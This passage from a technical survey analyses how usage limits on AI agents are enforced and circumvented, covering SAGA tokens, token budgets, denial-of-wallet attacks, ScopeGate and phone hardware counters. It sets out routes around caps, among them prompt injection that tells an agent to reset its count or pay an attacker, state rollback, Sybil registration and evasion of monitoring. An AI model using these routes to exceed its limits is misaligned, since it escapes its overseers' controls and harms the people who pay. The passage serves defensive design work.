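> (round trip to the Provider + 7 ms of cryptography) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up.

If Q, the number of requests each token allows, is 10, a hundred requests need ten trips to the Provider, compared with a hundred trips if Q is 1. A larger Q saves time but lets anyone who takes over an agent with a fresh token make more requests with it. In three test tasks with Q at 10 and the agents and Provider on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds, less than 0.6% of the total time.

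SAGA's overhead makes up a larger share of the total time as models get faster. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) repeated the meeting-scheduling task with a newer model, which took 8.3 seconds where the older one had taken 50. In the paper's more widely distributed set-up, SAGA's overhead was 0.323 seconds, about 3.5% of the total.

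### Why the receiver has a reason to count

The customer gains nothing by restoring her laptop from an old backup, because neither count is stored on the laptop. The supplier keeps the invoice agent's count on an ordinary computer and could easily alter it, but has no motive to, because the supplier is the one extra requests would harm. SAGA therefore needs no special hardware to protect this count from the supplier.

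By the same reasoning, a counterparty will not enforce every limit. If the developer allows the bookkeeping agent ten payments, a supplier has no reason to refuse an eleventh. A supplier that charges for each request may even welcome more requests than the customer intended. The party that keeps the count has an incentive to enforce the limit only if it also bears the loss when the limit is exceeded, and with payments the payer bears that loss.

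Each counterparty also counts only the requests it receives. An agent allowed thirty requests at each of fifty suppliers can make 1,500 in total, while each supplier sees only thirty. The Provider's counters can't enforce an overall limit either, because each covers a single pair of agents. Limiting an agent's total activity requires a count shared by all its contacts.

### A receiver that is compromised, restored or copied

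An attacker who controls the invoice agent's program can delete the quota check. This matters little if he only wanted what the agent could give him, because he already has it. It matters more if the agent holds other people's data, because the extra requests harm them rather than him. Prompt injection, which Syros and colleagues list as outside SAGA's goals, is a milder case because an injected message should not be able to waive the quota as long as ordinary code checks it without relying on the language model.

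An honest supplier, like a gateway, can also lose the count by restoring a backup. If a token was unused when the supplier made the backup, the supplier will then accept up to ten more requests with it before it expires.

One-time keys are a bigger problem. The invoice agent has to delete or cancel a key's secret half after use so that the key works only once, but restoring the backup brings that half back. If the bookkeeping agent has kept three old public halves, it can present them again and get three new tokens, good for thirty more requests in total, without asking the Provider. The user's signature on a one-time key doesn't cover an expiry date, so the old keys don't expire.

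Syros and colleagues do not include a receiver restored to an earlier state in their threat model. The Provider cannot reconstruct the request counts lost in a restore, because the requests never pass through it. The supplier's safest response would be to cancel all outstanding tokens and one-time keys and upload a new batch. Honest agents would then lose the requests left on their tokens and have to use another introduction.

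Running two copies of the invoice agent has a similar effect. A busy supplier might put both behind one network address, each with the same secret keys but its own list of tokens. The bookkeeping agent could then present one key to both copies and receive two tokens, allowing it sixty requests instead of thirty. SAGA's rule of one instance of an agent per device prevents this if the supplier follows it. Otherwise, the copies need to share a count and update it atomically, as several gateways do.

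### A dishonest Provider

SAGA's guarantees also depend on the Provider following the protocol, although it may try to learn who contacts whom. Laws and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAGA, examined what happens if an attacker takes over part of the Provider. In some of the sixteen attacks they carried out, the compromised part allowed contacts that the policy forbade.

A dishonest Provider cannot make one-time keys for the invoice agent, because it does not have the secret halves. But it can ignore the budget and give one agent the whole batch. If the supplier has uploaded 100 keys, the bookkeeping agent could make 1,000 requests instead of 30. Smaller batches would reduce that number, though the supplier would have to upload keys more often.

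Laws and colleagues compare three defences. The first runs the Provider on 3f + 1 machines that must agree on every change, so the system can tolerate up to f misbehaving machines. For the most common requests, this reduces throughput to about 1% of SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's traffic and database keeps about 95%, and auditing by users keeps about 85%.

The monitor compares the database after each request with what it should contain, so it should detect a counter that fails to fall. The auditors act as ordinary users and test whether the Provider rejects an invalid registration, carries out a revocation, blocks a forbidden contact and allows a permitted one. A Provider that ignored only the budgets would pass all four tests. To catch it, an auditor would have to use up a budget and then ask for one more key. Both monitoring and auditing detect a violation only after it has happened,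 when the extra requests may already have gone through.

### Copies share an allowance, but new agents get their own

If the customer starts twenty copies of the bookkeeping agent, they all have the same name and key. The Provider keeps one counter for that name, and the invoice agent keeps one count for each token, so the twenty copies share the same thirty requests. The same holds if the agent copies itself or the customer gives the agent's key to another program.

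One-time keys are too easy to pass on because the user's signature on a key identifies the receiving agent but not the agent to which the Provider gave the key. Laws and colleagues warn that an attacker who obtains such a key can use it later under a different identity. The invoice agent should therefore check its contact policy itself before it issues a token.

Registering new agents is a more effective way around the limit. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party appears under many identities. To counter it, Syros and colleagues require every agent to have a unique, registered identity tied to a human user. This makes an abusive agent traceable, but they describe no cap on how many agents a user may register. SAGA checks for a human when the account is created, and after that the user can register agents with a script.

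SAGA's example contact policy allows any agent of the user bob@mail.com 100 introductions. Each agent has its own counter, so ten agents would have 1,000. The policy also gives Alice's calendar agent 15 introductions, but any agent from her company without a more specific rule gets 25. Alice chooses her agents' names, so she can register a second one as "scheduler" and get 25 more.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how many agents one owner can have when registration is free. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's database contained 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. An allowance of ten requests per agent would have given the average owner about 880 requests. Fortune (2026) also reported that the site's exposed credentials would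 have let an outsider pose as any agent on the platform. The outsider could then have used up that agent's allowance.

Let n be the allowance per agent, a the number of agents per account and u the number of accounts per person. One person can then use

> n × a × u.

Verified accounts bring u down towards 1, but they take users' time, reduce their privacy, shut out people who cannot pass the check, and create a collection of personal data that an attacker can steal from the Provider. The check also depends on the reliability of the identity service behind it, and a person can still rent someone else's account. Because SAGA allows one account per human, a corrupted registration could take a person's only place and lock her out permanently, as Laws and colleagues point out.

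A limit per user removes the factor a from the product. The Provider already records who owns each agent, so it could keep one counter for all of Bob's agents. But they would then compete for the same allowance, and a single faulty agent could use it all. A company that runs hundreds of agents under one account would need a larger budget. A supplier that wants to limit people needs both this limit, to handle extra agents, and verification, to handle extra accounts.

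Fees make each new agent or account cost money without revealing who is behind it. If a new agent's thirty invoice requests are worth one cent each, a 50-cent registration fee makes adding that agent unprofitable. But no fee that honest users would accept will deter a fraudster who has a chance at thousands of dollars from each contact. A refundable deposit costs honest users less, but someone has to decide when to keep it.

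### Allowances that come from a signed grant

In SAGA, a new agent whose name matches a rule gets an allowance automatically. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose a scheme in which a new agent starts with no allowance. A user grants access by signing a token that names one agent, the service it may use and limits such as a spending budget. The agent can pass on a narrower grant to another agent, and the service checks every signature in the chain before it acts. A user who creates a thousand agents therefore gets no extra allowance unless someone signs grants to them. Carelessly chained grants can still multiply a budget, as they can at a gateway.

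In one example, a user gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 budget for a trip to Paris, and that agent gives a flight agent a signed token to spend $1,500 of it. An airline can check the token without a central registry, but the token shows only the limit, not how much has already been spent. If three airlines accept it and each counts only its own sales, the flight agent can spend $4,500.

Revocation raises the same difficulty. Subramanian and Sengupta say that a token is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke if services check it entirely offline, and they consider the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases. The service that answers those checks could also keep the running total, but every airline would then have to query it before each sale.

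## Limits kept inside the agent's own program

Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, include limits that need no server. The program counts its own steps, tool calls or tokens and stops at a maximum. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers bill by them. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) compared eight major frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Amazon Bedrock. All eight could cap the number of steps and the running time, and all had at least partial support for token limits. None supported a budget in money or had a rule to stop a supervisor agent from giving other agents more than its own budget.

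These limits mainly protect the person who pays for the agent from the agent's mistakes. The customer wants a limit that stops the bookkeeping agent from running up a bill on her account, but she may want the developer's cap of ten payments to fail.

### A catalogue of overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected public reports of agents that overspent. Khan started with agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, and kept those that offered a budget setting or had a fault report whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan then searched these projects' fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "max_turns", and included a report if it gave a loss in dollars or tokens, described a specific fault, or contained a maintainer's admission of the problem.

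This produced 110 entries from 21 projects, dated 2023 to April 2026. Khan classes 63 of them as confirmed incidents. The rest are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases. The causes below cover all 110 entries:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Endless retries | 27 |
| Costs that the operator cannot see properly | 22 |
| Prompts that keep growing | 13 |
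| Stored data that keeps growing | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the model provider | 6 |
| Images and other input besides text | 6 |

These counts are rough. When a second person sorted the entries by cause, the two sorters agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). They agreed much better on whether an entry was an incident, a gap or a request. The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan selected projects partly for having them. A check of 20 popular projects chosen without budget keywords found candidate reports in 12, but only one person judged them.

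One of the incidents involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a session grows too long for the model to read at once, the program compacts it by replacing the history with a summary. For one user, this process looped and ran up a bill of $235 in four days. A fix came two days after the report. Another entry in the catalogue links to at least ten reports of similar loops, filed between August and December 2025.

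The other case comes from Mastra, a framework in which a second model, the observer, condenses the agent's history to keep its memory manageable. During runs with many tool calls, a single observer call used up to 2 million tokens, and the observer became the main expense. Capping the number of calls would not have helped, because a single call could be that large.

### Why one call can exceed the budget

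A program can count a payment against the limit before making it, because each payment is one use. But the cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes. Ye and Tan point out that the total is available only after the call ends, and that even services that send the answer piece by piece typically report the full usage at the end.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10,000 tokens and has spent 9,500. The program checks whether anything is left, finds 500 tokens and makes the next call, which uses 4,000. The total is then 13,500, or 35% over budget, and the program can only refuse later calls.

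If B is the budget and no call can use more than m tokens, a program that checks this way and makes one call at a time stays below B + m. Parallel calls make the excess larger. If three calls of 4,000 tokens each start when the agent has used 9,500, all three pass the check and the total reaches 21,500.

In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. They report no violations of their conservation rule in any of the 50 trials. That rule requires the agents' budgets to add up to no more than the overall budget, so an agent can exceed its own budget without breaking the rule.

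Their best-known result is a 90% reduction in token use when one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. Limited runs had 50,000 tokens, six model calls and three rounds of revision, and the agents received messages showing how much they had left. The other runs had no token limit and up to six rounds. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The token limit cannot have stopped any of the 70 limited runs, because the variance in their token use was 10.1 million, and a single run of 50,000 tokens would alone have raised it to about 31 million. The reduction must have come from something else, such as the limits on rounds and model calls or the messages.

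To stay within the budget, the program has to reserve the most a call could use before making it. If 500 tokens were left, it would refuse a call that might use 4,000. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer that runs agents, reserves tokens for both the prompt and the answer. After the call, it replaces the reservation with the actual usage, or counts the maximum if it can't establish what happened. This resembles ToolFence's treatment of uncertain payments, except that the amount on hold is an estimate. Agent libOS also counts each use against the agent and every agent above it in the chain of delegation, as a gateway can do with delegated tokens.

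### Budgets that the compiler protects

A correct check still fails if a programmer forgets to make it atomic. Khan's remedy is a library for the programming language Rust in which a budget has an *affine type*, meaning that the program may use each budget value at most once. The compiler, which translates the source code into a runnable program, enforces the rule and rejects any code that breaks it:

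```
budget = new_budget(1000)
(rest, receipt) = spend(budget, 400)   // rest is a new budget of 600
spend(budget, 400)                     // compiler error: budget already used
spend(rest, 400)                       // accepted
```

Spending consumes the old budget and returns a new one with the remainder. In most languages, the third line would run and spend from an amount that was no longer there. Similarly, a supervisor that delegates work splits its budget into two new ones, gives one to a worker and can no longer use the original. The program also cannot copy a budget.

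The compiler cannot determine how much of the budget a call will use, so the program checks this while it runs. It uses ordinary subtraction to compare the reserved amount with what is left, and refuses the call if the amount is too large. The affine type ensures that no two parts of the program subtract from the same budget. A stricter *linear* type would require the program to use every budget exactly once. Khan chose the affine version because discarding an unspent budget can only reduce spending, so the cap still holds.

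To test what this adds, Khan ran three agents at once under a shared spending cap. Each model call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the programs estimated it at 31 thousandths.

| Program | Cap | Agents that ran | Spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
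| Rust, budget split in three | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded its cost. With a lock and a cap of 60, the first agent reserved 31, which left too little for another. Splitting the same cap equally gave each agent 20, so none could start. Splitting was therefore safe at that cap but less useful than locking. With a cap of 100, each agent's share was 33, which was enough to start.

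The model's settings made its answers nearly identical, so the 30 trials are close to one observation repeated. Still, the result in every row follows from the arithmetic. A fifth version, in Rust with a shared budget and a lock, also stayed under the cap. The affine type's advantage over a correct lock is that the faulty version does not compile, as Khan confirmed with three attempts to write it in Rust. It is no better at limiting spending. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python worked just as well.

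Khan also compared the library with five existing set-ups on an agent that kept retrying a failed task, with a cap of two cents. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and the library never did. Three of the five, the step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, count steps regardless of their cost. The other two, a spending monitor added to LangGraph and a budget in the LiteLLM proxy, track spending but check it only after a call returns. In 160 further runs with varying randomness in the model's answers, the library neither exceeded its cap nor blocked a call that would have stayed within it.

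Reserving the worst-case cost ties up money, since the default estimate averaged 6.2 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the prompt's tokens first brought the estimate close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. The library also relies on the provider's usage reports when it returns the unspent part of a reservation. In a simulation where the provider reported only half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 exceeded the cap, by 138% on average.

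Khan says the compiler's protection directly addresses the 12 catalogue entries about missing or broken budget features. However, a developer would first have to build the framework around the library, and none of the 21 projects is written in Rust. For the other entries, the cap limits the bill but doesn't fix the fault.

### Caps against a tool that runs up the bill

A malicious tool can cause the same kind of overrun. In a *denial-of-wallet* attack, it returns a long but plausible answer and suggests another call. The agent keeps the answer in its history, and the provider charges to reread that history at every later step.

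Let P be the length of the initial prompt, T the length of each tool answer and N the number of model calls. The total input is

> N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T.

If P and T are both 1,000 tokens, ten calls read 55,000 tokens and twenty read 210,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the bill. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured attack sessions that cost up to $3.40 at list prices, while harmless ones cost at most 2.5 cents.

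They put four caps in the agent's program. At the medium setting, it stops under any of these conditions:

- The prompt exceeds 20,000 tokens in one turn, or the session exceeds 50,000.
- The prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one turn, or by more than 2,000 if that is also over three times the length of the first prompt.
- The agent exceeds five tool-using turns in a row, three tool calls in one turn or 15 calls in total.
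- The session's cost exceeds $0.10.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks under strict, medium and relaxed settings, and the caps stopped every one. A recording can't adapt to a defence, so they also constructed seven sessions to exercise the different caps, keeping prompt growth below its threshold in six of them. The caps stopped these sessions too, at a cost of up to $0.105. The excess over $0.10 is the overshoot that Ye and Tan describe, because the cost cap stops only the calls after the one that crosses it. The caps also stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and a provider's limit on message size ended the other two before the caps could.

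Fixed caps also stop legitimate work. The medium limit on consecutive tool use interrupted all 60 test workflows of eight to twelve steps. In a separate test, agents completed 13 of 24 tasks under a fixed cost cap of $0.10, and 22 when the program raised the cap to $0.13 and then $0.16 as ordinary code confirmed that they had reached set milestones. The researchers did not test a fixed cap of $0.16, so part of the improvement may come from the larger budget. The milestone rule does make it harder for a malicious tool to get the cap raised by claiming progress.

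### Access to a tool is not permission for every call

A cap limits the number or cost of calls without determining whether each one is allowed. *Agent libOS* keeps budget and permission separate, so a remaining budget never authorises an action by itself. Frameworks often control permission only by limiting which tools the agent can see. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this a capability gate. Such a gate is looser than a capability as defined earlier, which specifies the object as well as the operation.

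Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. None of the three, by default, compared the values in a tool call with a policy and refused the call on a mismatch. In LangChain, for example, the model produces the name of a tool and its arguments. The program looks up the name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. A request to pay an attacker's account passes because the account number is properly formed text.

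This is a case of the *confused deputy*, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. The finding concerns defaults, since developers can add their own checks or ask for a user's approval. The audit also did not cover any checks that Stripe's remote servers may perform.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if the tool is on a list, sensitive arguments have approved values and the amount is below a ceiling. For actions such as payments, the policy can also require a unique key that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. In tests, ScopeGate blocked 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls by a model that saw the reasons for earlier refusals and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate control calls.

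An earlier version of ScopeGate had a bug that could occur in any budget check. The code refused a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Every such comparison with NaN ("not a number"), a special value in computer arithmetic, is false, so a payment of NaN passed. The corrected code permits a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. A counter should likewise permit a call only when a check confirms that enough budget remains.

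ScopeGate does not replace a usage limit because its published algorithm compares each payment with the ceiling separately and keeps no running total. A hundred payments of $50 would all pass a $50 ceiling. The unique key stops the same payment from going through twice if the receiving service checks for repeats, but it does not limit new payments with new keys. The bookkeeping agent would need both ScopeGate's check on the recipient and a count of payments.

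### Who can get around the limit

All of these defences assume that the program still runs as its developer wrote it. Mellafe Zuvic's attacker controls text that the model reads but cannot change the code or the policy. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the malicious tool has no special access to the victim's machine. Khan warns that code outside the library's protected part can get around the cap, and that anyone allowed to call the budget-creating function can make a new budget.

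Suppose the bookkeeping agent counts its ten payments in its own program. Whether the limit holds depends on what goes wrong:

| What happens | Does the limit of ten hold? |
|---|---|
| The agent retries a payment in an endless loop | Yes |
| An email tells the model to keep paying, and the agent can only use the payment tool | Yes |
| An email tells the model to reset the count, and the agent can run any command on the laptop | No |
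| The customer deletes the check from the program | No |
| The customer restores a copy saved before the first payment | No |
| The customer takes the payment key and calls the bank herself | No |

In the first two rows, ordinary code refuses the eleventh payment whatever the model writes, provided that the check is atomic and the count survives a restart. In the third row, an attacker who injects an instruction can use the host's powers through the agent and is no longer limited to the calls that the program counts. A developer can reduce this risk by denying the agent general access to the machine, but that does not restrict the customer.

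Affine types do not help in the last three rows. The compiler checks only the developer's source code, so the customer can modify the finished program or compile her own version without the check. Restoring a saved copy does not break the affine rule, because each running copy spends its budget only once. Khan's guarantee also covers only a single running process. If the agent starts with a new budget of ten every time it launches, the customer can get around the limit by restarting it.

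The successful tests of in-program caps are therefore evidence that the caps work against faults and attacks that leave the program intact, but not that they would stop a customer who wants more uses than the developer allowed. This gap matters little for a limit on the customer's own spending, since she would only be raising her own bill.

### What the provider's cap cannot express

Model providers offer caps on their own servers that let a developer limit the length of a single answer or an account's monthly spending. Changing the program on the laptop does not change these caps, so Khan considers them stronger, within what they cover, than any cap in the program. Zhang and colleagues also recommend them as an overall limit, with tighter limits for each task inside the program.

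If the agent uses the customer's own account, she can raise the cap. If it uses the developer's account and the key is on her laptop, she can't raise the cap, but she can use the key to spend what is left on something else.

Provider caps are also coarse. A limit on the length of an answer does not restrict the number of calls. An account limit of $100 does not stop one of twenty agents from spending it all. Khan notes that an account cap cannot set separate budgets for agents within one session or combine spending at several providers. If the bookkeeping agent uses two providers and each allows $100, it can spend $200.

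A model provider also can't tell how many payments the agent has made at the bank. One model call can lead to several payments, and a customer who calls the bank directly uses no tokens. The developer could have the bank or a gateway count the payments instead, but neither can count an operation that runs entirely on the laptop.

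## Counters in phones: the iPhone 5c passcode limit and Android's limited-use keys

A phone has to unlock without a connection, so it must count wrong passcode guesses itself rather than rely on a server. Here the owner wants the limit to hold, and the adversary is a thief or police force that has the phone and therefore the host's powers. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, so ten guesses give a thief a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a randomly chosen code. A thief with unlimited guesses is certain to find it.

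### The iPhone 5c kept its count in ordinary memory

The iPhone 5c calculates the key to its user's data from the passcode and a secret number, the UID, built into the phone's main chip. Software cannot read the UID, so a thief has to try every passcode guess on the phone itself and cannot speed up the guessing by copying the encrypted data to a faster computer.

According to Skorobogatov's *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (2016), the iPhone 5c made the user wait about 5 seconds after five wrong passcodes in a row. Further wrong guesses raised the wait to 1, 5, 15 and finally 60 minutes. The owner could also set the phone to delete all its data after ten wrong guesses in a row.

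The phone stored its count of wrong guesses in flash memory, an ordinary storage chip separate from the main chip. Skorobogatov copied the contents of the flash memory, entered six wrong passcodes and restored the copy. The phone then accepted another six before it imposed the one-minute wait. The count never reached ten, so the phone never deleted its data. This attack applies the copying argument from the bookkeeping agent's laptop to a real product.

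Only the freshness requirement failed. Every guess still went through the phone's check, and Skorobogatov did not change the software that performed it. He also did not need to decrypt the memory, because the phone had written the old contents and accepted them as genuine.

He tried two versions of the attack. One restored the original memory chip after every six guesses, and the other swapped in copies prepared in advance:

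| Method | Time per six guesses | All four-digit passcodes | All six-digit passcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the original chip | 90 seconds | About 40 hours | Memory would probably wear out first |
| Swap in prepared copies | 45 seconds | About 20 hours | About 3 months |

Skorobogatov calculated the total times from the length of one cycle rather than timing complete searches. These times are maximums, and a search for a random passcode would take half as long on average. Flash memory typically wears out after a few thousand rewrites. Restoring the original chip takes up to 1,667 rewrites for a four-digit passcode but more than 160,000 for a six-digit one.

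The attack used off-the-shelf electronic parts that cost less than $100 in total. It also took considerable skill, because the connection between the two chips was undocumented and a simple copy of the memory did not work at first. Skorobogatov considers most of these obstacles security through obscurity. They slowed him down, but once he understood them, the phone still could not distinguish an old count from the latest one. He suggests remedies including stronger authentication between the chips, a challenge-and-response protocol against replayed data, and longer passcodes.

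### The FBI dispute

Skorobogatov's work followed a public dispute over another iPhone 5c, which the FBI had recovered after the San Bernardino terrorist attack in December 2015. In February 2016, the FBI announced that it could not unlock the phone. It asked Apple for a version of the operating system that would disable some security features, and when Apple declined, it obtained a court order. In March, less than a day before a hearing, the Justice Department requested a delay. It then dropped its demand, saying it had accessed the data.

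Several experts had suggested restoring the phone's memory from copies. The FBI's director, James Comey, rejected the idea at a press conference on 24 March, saying "It doesn't work". Skorobogatov's paper, published that September, showed that the method works, but not how the FBI got into its phone. The security expert Schneier concluded in *Recovering an iPhone 5c Passcode* that the FBI needed computer-security expertise rather than backdoors.

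The software that the FBI requested would have broken a different requirement, that the monitor stay intact, because it would have replaced the code that enforced the limit. Apple could refuse to write the replacement, but its refusal did not protect the count in the flash memory.

### Apple's counter lockboxes

Every iPhone since the 5s has a Secure Enclave, a small processor inside the main chip that handles keys and passcodes separately from the rest of the phone. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, this processor has no permanent storage, so it uses a separate memory that nothing else in the phone is connected to. Devices first released in autumn 2020 or later have a storage chip with *counter lockboxes*, each of which holds a count and what is needed to recover a secret.

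To set up a lockbox, the Secure Enclave calculates a value p from the passcode and the UID and sends it to the storage chip. The chip has its own secret key, k, and generates a random number, s. From these it derives two values:

> (v, e) = F(p, k, s)

The phone derives the keys to the user's data from the secret value e. The chip uses the value v to recognise the right passcode later. It stores s, v, the count and the maximum number of attempts, and returns e to the Secure Enclave. The chip does not have to store e, because it can recalculate e when someone enters the right passcode.

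An attempt to unlock the phone then goes as follows:

1. The Secure Enclave calculates p from the passcode that the user has entered and sends it to the storage chip.
2. The chip adds one to the count.
3. If the count now exceeds the maximum, which is ten on an iPhone, the chip erases the lockbox.
4. Otherwise the chip calculates F(p, k, s). If the result matches v, it returns e and sets the count back to 0.

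The chip counts each attempt before it checks the passcode, so a thief who cuts the power between the two steps still uses up a guess. Once the chip has erased s, even the right passcode no longer produces e. Restoring the flash memory would bring back the encrypted files but not the number needed to decrypt them.

Moving only the count to a secure chip would not have been enough. The main chip would check with the secure chip that guesses remained, then calculate the key itself, as the iPhone 5c did. Anyone who could change the main chip's software could remove that check, so the software the FBI wanted would probably still have worked. Someone able to tamper with the connection between the chips could also forge a reply that guesses remained. With a lockbox, removing the check doesn't help, because the data stays locked without e, which only the storage chip can produce. The two chips also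 encrypt and authenticate their messages, which protects against forged replies.

Storing the secret in a separate memory also fails to protect the limit if someone can copy that memory. In devices with chips older than the A12, the Secure Enclave used EEPROM, a simple type of rewritable memory. Apple says the EEPROM had no dedicated security hardware and only its physical connection kept other components out. The A12 generation introduced a storage chip with its own key, tamper detection and an encrypted connection, and the 2020 version added the lockboxes. The limit now holds only if nobody can read or rewrite that chip's contents. Apple's page describes the intended design, not independent test results.

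The Secure Enclave has a similar problem while running, because its working memory is part of the phone's ordinary memory. The Enclave attaches a check value to each block of data, which exposes changes but not rollback. Since the A11 chip, each block also has a number that changes with every write. A tree of further check values protects these numbers, and its top is kept inside the Secure Enclave, much as Maheshwari and colleagues kept their database's fingerprint in trusted storage.

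A lockbox limits consecutive wrong guesses but not total uses, because entering the right passcode resets the count to 0. The bookkeeping agent's customer knows her own passcode, so this kind of counter could not limit her to ten payments.

### Android keys with a maximum number of uses

Android's limited-use keys come closer to what the developer needs. Android's Keystore creates keys that an app can use but cannot read. From Android 12 onwards, the app can set a maximum number of uses for a new key, according to Google's reference page *KeyGenParameterSpec.Builder*. Signing or decrypting with the key lowers the number of remaining uses by one, but operations with the public half of a key pair are unlimited. When no uses remain, Keystore marks the key for deletion and rejects further attempts to use it.

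If the bookkeeping agent ran on a phone, its developer could have it sign payments with a key limited to ten uses and arrange for the bank to accept only payments signed with that key. The bank would also have to reject any payment it had already processed, because resending a signed payment does not use the key again.

How well this limit holds depends on whether secure hardware or only the Android system enforces it. The secure hardware is either a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated part of the phone's processor, or StrongBox, a separate security chip. Google's reference page divides this hardware into three groups:

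- Some cannot enforce a maximum at all, so Android does it in software.
- Some can enforce only a maximum of one use.
- Some can enforce larger numbers.

An app can check through Android which group its phone belongs to. *Limited use key* (Wu, 2021), a change to Android's source code, added the files used to declare a phone's group.

When Google introduced limited-use keys, it did not expect any TEE to enforce a use count above one, because secure storage is limited, though it said some might enforce a count of one. OmniROM's *Add limited use keys related tag into KeyMint aidl*, a copy of the original source change in a variant of Android, contains this specification for makers of secure hardware. In the accompanying test, if only software enforces a key's single-use limit, the key can start a second operation in the secure hardware without an error, so only Android prevents its reuse.

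The shortage of storage matters because phones usually keep keys outside the secure hardware, in encrypted files that only the hardware can open. According to Google's documentation of Keystore's features, each file includes the restrictions on its key, and the key stops working if anyone changes them. This is enough for a permanent restriction, such as "only for signing", but a count of remaining uses stored in the file would be open to rollback, so the hardware needs protected memory for every limited key. For a single-use key, it can invalidate the key in that memory after the first use.

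Android's system components can also limit how many times a key is used between restarts, but Google does not offer this limit to apps. Google requires the hardware to have room for only four such keys. The count does not have to survive a restart, so anyone can get a new allowance by restarting the phone.

If a phone can enforce only a one-use limit on each key, a developer who needs ten uses could create ten single-use keys, provided the secure hardware has room. The bank would then have to accept any of the ten keys.

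### How Android counts in software

When the hardware doesn't enforce the limit, Android keeps the count in a database. In OmniROM's *Keystore 2.0*, another copy of a Google source change, the secure hardware first completes each operation, such as making a signature. Android then checks and lowers the count in a single database transaction before passing the signature to the app. If two requests arrive with one use left, the hardware may produce two signatures, but the app receives only one.

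This order is safe as long as Android is intact. A modified system could release both signatures or skip the transaction.

The database is also in the phone's general storage, so a limit enforced in software could in principle fail the way the iPhone 5c's did. Android's start-up check verifies that the phone is running the right system code, but that code can still read an old count. Whether an owner could restore an old copy of the database depends on how the phone protects its storage.

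### What a server can learn from attestation

The bank should not rely on the app for any of this information, because the app gets it from Android, and a modified system could falsely report that the hardware enforces the limit. *Attestation* gives the bank better evidence. The phone produces a certificate that describes the key, and the bank checks whether the certificate's chain of signatures leads back to a trusted root certificate. The bank can supply a random value for the certificate to include, which proves that the phone created the key in response to the bank's request.

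Google's *Key and ID attestation* describes two lists in this certificate, one of restrictions that the secure hardware enforces and one of restrictions that Android enforces. The maximum number of uses can appear in either. The bank can rely on a limit in the hardware list as long as nobody has compromised the secure hardware. Google describes TEEs as moderately resistant to direct hardware attacks and StrongBox as highly resistant.

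For a limit in the software list, the bank must also check that the phone's bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is locked and that the certificate gives the start-up state as "Verified". Checking the lock alone is not enough, because an owner may have installed her own system and locked the phone again, in which case the state is "SelfSigned".

The certificate describes the key and the phone as they were when the key was created. The bank can learn from it that the key started with ten uses, but not how many are left. The certificate is also available only for key pairs, so a server cannot use it to check the limit on a symmetric key, which uses the same secret to encrypt and decrypt.

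### When the owner has replaced the system

Some phones allow their owners to unlock the bootloader and install a different system. The effect on a limited key depends on when the phone created it:

| State of the phone | Limit enforced by secure hardware | Limit enforced only by Android |
|---|---|---|
| Original system, bootloader locked | Holds | Holds unless someone restores an old count |
| Replaced system, key created before the change | Key does not work | Key does not work |
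| Replaced system, key created after the change | Holds | Does not hold |

The keys in the second row stop working because the secure hardware ties every key to the lock state and to the public key that verifies the system's signature. If either changes, the hardware won't use existing keys until the owner restores the original state and starts a system with the original signature. A customer who registers a key with the bank on an unmodified phone therefore can't use it after installing a system that ignores the count.

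In the third row, she creates the key under her own system. If only software enforces the limit, her system can use the key as often as she likes. The certificate shows the start-up state as "Unverified" or "SelfSigned", so the bank can recognize this risk and refuse to register the key.

If the secure hardware enforces the limit, the bank could accept the key even from a modified phone, because the key can't make more signatures than the limit allows. But the customer's system controls what the key signs and which program uses it, so the limit isn't tied to the developer's agent. The certificate names the app, but Android supplies that name, and a modified system can supply a false one.

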